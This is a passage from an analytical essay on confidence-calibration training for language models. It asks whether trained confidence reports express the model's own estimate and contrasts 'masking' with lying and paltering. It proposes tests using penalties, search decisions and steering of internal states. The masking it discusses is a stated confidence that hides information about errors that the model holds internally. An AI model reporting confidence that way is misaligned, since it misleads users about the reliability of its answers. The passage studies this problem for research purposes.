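Platt scaling converts a model's confidence numbers with a formula outside the model. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* does something close to this. It freezes the model's original weights, adds small trainable modules, and takes the confidence from an added output layer. That number may draw on a great deal of information inside the model, but the model never writes it as part of an answer.

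Ordinary confidence training is harder to classify because it changes the same network that answers the question, as if the editor were inside the forecaster. Whether the stated number is the model's own depends more on whether the model uses it than on whether the network produced it. If producing it were enough, every report would be the model's own by definition. For example, the changed weights might only turn 95 into 70 in the last layer, while the rest of the network still used 95. The editor's 70% would become the forecaster's own estimate if she read it in the newspaper, believed it, and planned her day accordingly.

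The experimental evidence is mixed. After ConfTuner's training, the final number often contradicted the confidence expressed in the model's own reasoning, suggesting that training had changed only the number. But the Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained also hedged more in its reasoning, so its training must have affected more than the final number.

### Is there one estimate to report?

Both thought experiments assume that the forecaster has her own estimate. It is less clear whether a language model has one, or which signal would reveal it.

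Other signals can disagree with the target. Gani and colleagues found that different estimators give different results for the same reasoning, and Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe ranked a trained model's answers better than its stated confidence did. But disagreement alone doesn't show that the model has a competing estimate. Even when the disagreement is informative, a probe may be computing an estimate that the model never makes.

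Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that the usual signals measure a model's own estimate at all. They ask whether models have *credences*, which are degrees of confidence that, together with an agent's goals, explain what it does. They find this plausible but not established. Even if credences exist, they argue, the usual methods may fail to measure them:

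- **Stated confidence** comes from random sampling, so the model may state a different number on the next run.
- **Sampled agreement** depends on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature *T*, which controls how random the sampling is.
- **Answer probability** applies to tokens, while a credence applies to a claim.

Temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one single-token answer has a probability of 0.7 at *T* = 1 and the only alternative has 0.3. The first answer's probability is about 0.84 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.60 at *T* = 2, although the model's weights haven't changed. Keeling and Street accept that *T* = 1, the usual value in training, may be a natural choice, but they see no account of why agreement at that setting should reveal a credence.

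Probes don't settle the question either. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict which claims are true even if the model had only desires about them, as long as the strength of those desires correlated with truth.

This skepticism supports the premise that nothing identifies the target as the model's estimate, but it also casts doubt on the argument's starting definition of honesty. If a model has no estimate of its own, its reports can't express or misrepresent one, so no training could make them honest in that sense. Developers could still make the reports more accurate and more useful, which are the other two kinds of goodness Murphy describes.

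Newer evidence makes it more plausible that models have a credence-like state. Steering Gemma's hidden states toward high confidence made the model abstain far less often, so a state related to confidence affects its choices. But stated confidence and answer probability each helped predict when models would abstain, which fits models having several partial estimates better than a single one. If models have several, Eikema and colleagues need to justify choosing sampled agreement as the target as much as they would any other estimate.

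Lin and colleagues don't have to choose which signal counts as a model's estimate, because their definition of honesty covers everything the model represents internally. By this standard, a report falls short if it can't convey information about correctness that the model represents. They also argue that a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. This is a good reply to the worry that a model merely imitates a calibrated person, since GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ greatly from a person's. It is less convincing against masking, because a learned correction can also give good calibration across many questions.

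The argument therefore succeeds for anyone who thinks an honest report must express the model's own estimate. Someone who defines honesty as accuracy can reject it when the target is correctness, but not when the target is answer probability or sampled agreement, because stated confidence can match either of those perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

### Masking and lying

Masking is different from lying. Philosophers disagree about how to define a lie, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition, in which a speaker lies by making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false and intends that person to believe.

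A lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery. By the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. Similarly, if a model's real confidence were 0.95 and it stated 0.70 in order to mislead, the statement would be a lie even if 70% of such answers were right. A model that states 0.85 for York because that is its real estimate is mistaken about York but isn't lying.

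Confidence training doesn't by itself give a model an intention to mislead. RLCR's reward depends only on the stated number and whether the answer is right, not on what readers come to believe, so it doesn't directly favor a model that wants to mislead them. According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers argue that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Without that condition, a lie would still require the speaker to believe the statement is false, which again raises the question of whether a model has an estimate of its own.

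The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a broader definition of lying as any behavior whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Masking deprives users of information, but under a correctness reward this isn't its function, because the model would get a higher reward by using that information in its report. A reward for matching answer probability can penalize the model for using that information, but even then the omission is a side effect.

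Masking has more in common with *paltering*, which means misleading someone with a true statement. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. A confidence of 0.6 for all hundred answers is also true on average but hides large differences between them. However, Mary intends to mislead John, and the training doesn't give the model such an intention.

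Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction. It describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs, but its rule against conveying more or less confidence than the model has applies whatever the intent. A model's stated confidence could therefore break that rule without being deceptive. The intent to mislead may instead come from developers. If they know that a probe identifies many errors that the stated confidence misses, and still advertise that confidence as all the information the model has about its errors, they mislead users.

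### What would show that the estimate changed

Bets could show whether the forecaster had changed their mind or only their words. A model can be tested similarly, using a decision that confidence training never rewarded. Suppose training lowers the model's stated confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 for certain kinds of answers. Researchers then ask similar questions without asking how confident it is. A right answer earns 1 point, passing earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 4, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. A model that still relies on an estimate of 0.95 should answer, while one whose estimate has fallen to 0.70 should pass.

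A model that answers despite a penalty may just be bad at using penalties. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on prompts that stated different risk thresholds, its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold. So researchers should confirm that a model responds to penalties before training its confidence.

Yona and colleagues count acting on uncertainty as part of metacognition, which suggests other decisions to examine. A model with a search tool has to decide when to search and how much to trust the results over its own beliefs. If the model's estimate for York really fell from 0.95 to 0.70, it should look up the answer more often and give up York more readily when a search result names Glasgow. The model should make these changes on its own, because if a separate program reads the stated number and starts the search, the search shows only that the number is useful.

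If training improves a model's underlying estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, related judgments should change as well, but the results are mixed. Probe-SD made a model's confidence in competing answers more coherent without directly training for coherence, which is consistent with a better estimate. But Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to rate its answers did not help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, which looks more like the model learned a routine for one format.

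Even if all these behaviors changed together, the model could have learned several separate habits. The best evidence would be an internal state that controls both the stated number and the other decisions. Researchers could steer that state, check whether stated confidence, passing and searching all change, and then compare the state's values before and after training. If the state now indicates less confidence in answers the model used to overrate, the model's estimate has changed. If its values are the same but it has more influence on the stated number, training has exposed an existing estimate, as Guo and colleagues propose. If steering changes only the stated number, the trained weights are acting like the silent editor.
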